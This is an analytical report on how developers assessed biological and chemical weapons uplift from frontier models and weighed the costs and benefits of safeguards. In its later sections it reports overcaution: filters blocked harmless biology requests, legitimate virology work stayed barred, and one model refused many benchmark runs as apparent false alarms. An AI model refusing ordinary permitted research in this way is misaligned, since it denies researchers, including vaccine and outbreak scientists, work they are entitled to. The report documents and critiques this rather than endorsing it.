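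The decision rested more on human judgment. Biologists who tried to get dangerous help from the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved experts meaningful time. No expert rated it at the level of a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, that its plans were overly optimistic, and that it sometimes misrepresented published findings. Catching these mistakes required expertise, so the people who most needed the model's help would have had the most trouble using it safely.

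Some evidence pointed the other way. In a defensive exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those without, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. With only five teams, the exercise can't show that AI replaces specialists, but it makes the CB-2 judgment less certain.

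Anthropic had already called its finding on the previous model, Mythos 5, a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore gave both Mythos 5 and the newer model wider safeguards than it gave weaker models, even though it found that neither of the two had reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to the threshold for new weapons, so findings from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

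Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below CB-2, but they had three criticisms:

- The judgment depended on a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemical weapons. One of those three gave the model a score of 0, while the other two compared it to a knowledgeable expert.
- Anthropic may have given the model too little computing power on the RNA task. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources, measured by cost.
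- Anthropic did not report any independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it gave outside evaluators access to the model for other risks.

The first and third criticisms are the more serious. A larger computing budget might have raised the RNA score, but that score was already high, and the expert judgments decided the outcome. A few different reviewers could have led to a different conclusion. An independent assessor with access to the unpublished results could check, without revealing anything dangerous, whether Anthropic weighed them fairly.

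### When should developers act on ambiguous evidence?

Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in 2025 when it added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out serious risk. The case for such precautions is that the possible harm is enormous. In the scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the median expert thought safeguards would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that would prevent an average of 850 deaths a year. A forecaster who gave the scenario only a 10% chance would still expect the safeguards to save 85 lives a year.

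The time needed to build safeguards is another reason to act early. According to METR's post, filters for dangerous requests probably took months to develop. If a developer starts only after a trial has found large uplift, the safeguards will arrive too late or delay a release. Testing them early with real users can also reduce the number of harmless requests they block.

False alarms are hard to avoid because almost everyone who asks about biology has a legitimate reason. If one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, a filter that catches 99% of malicious conversations but wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block about 1,000 innocent conversations for every malicious one. These numbers are invented, but any filter for a very rare danger has this problem.

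Anthropic's experience shows that safeguards can hinder harmless work. At the June launch, Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. Blocked questions went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, which reduced the harm to users. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

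Some ordinary research still triggered the safeguards. The next version, Fable 5.1, refused many SpatialBench Verified runs, and nearly all of these refusals appear to have been false alarms, since the tasks have so little to do with weapons.

People who develop vaccines and detect outbreaks also need virology, so blocking it could slow their work and leave people less safe. In October 2026 the UK government announced a project for this kind of work in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It has up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments to use AI against biological threats.

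Giving vetted researchers access to less restricted models eases this conflict. Anthropic has such a program for life scientists and had expanded it by the time it released Mythos 5.2 in November. But vetting takes time and may favor established institutions over small laboratories and independent researchers.

More burdensome responses should therefore require stronger evidence. A jump on an assay benchmark doesn't justify new restrictions on biology. Expert-level results on a dual-use test are a good reason to prepare safeguards, apply narrow ones and fund a laboratory trial. If a trial then showed a large increase in what novices could do, the case for broad restrictions would be much stronger, even if they significantly hindered research. Developers can make these decisions more credible by publishing in advance which results would lead them to tighten or loosen their safeguards.

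This gradual approach works only if a developer can revise its decision after a release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards if a new trial shows more uplift than expected. If it lets people download the model, it cannot take those copies back, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before release.
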